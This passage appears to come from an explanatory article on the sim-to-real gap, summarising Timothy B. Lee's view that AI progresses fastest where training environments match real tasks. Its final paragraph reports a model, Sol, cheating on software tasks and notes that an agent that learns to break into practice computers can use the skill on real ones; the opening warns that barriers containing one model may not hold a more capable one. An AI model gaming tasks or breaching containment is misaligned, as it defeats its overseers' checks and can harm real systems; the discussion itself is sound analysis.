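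These cases show that a test can do harm, but they are not evidence against training in closed games or physics simulators. Engineers have to secure the training itself when an agent is connected to a network, unlike when they train a robot arm in simulation. Barriers that contained one model may not contain a more capable one.

### Lee's argument about work beyond robotics

The journalist Timothy B. Lee, writing in Understanding AI in November 2026, extends the idea of the sim-to-real gap from robots to AI in general. He argues that AI has improved fastest where a training environment can reproduce the real task almost exactly. AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself, and its skill carried over to games against people because the rules were the same. Programming languages also have exact rules, and the Lean language lets a computer check mathematical proofs.

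Most office work, Lee continues, involves other people and the wider world, which are almost impossible to simulate. He therefore doubts the common expectation that AI will massively disrupt other professions in 2027 or 2028. In 2017, Saunders and colleagues similarly doubted that simulation could make learning safe around people, because it is hard to simulate how a person changes strategy in response to an AI system.

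The argument is about how quickly AI can learn a job and does not rule out slower routes. Lee himself describes two for robots. Developers can pay people to produce training data, or they can deploy a machine that does not yet work well so that it improves through use. His comparison would be stronger with paired measurements like those in robotics, such as a legal assistant's results with simulated clients and with real ones.

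A small gap between the training environment and the real world also doesn't guarantee safety. Sol cheated on software tasks, even though Lee considers the gap in software very small. The rules of a programming language determine what a program does, but not whether it does what the user wanted. A small gap also means that an agent that learns to break into practice computers can use the same skill on real ones.
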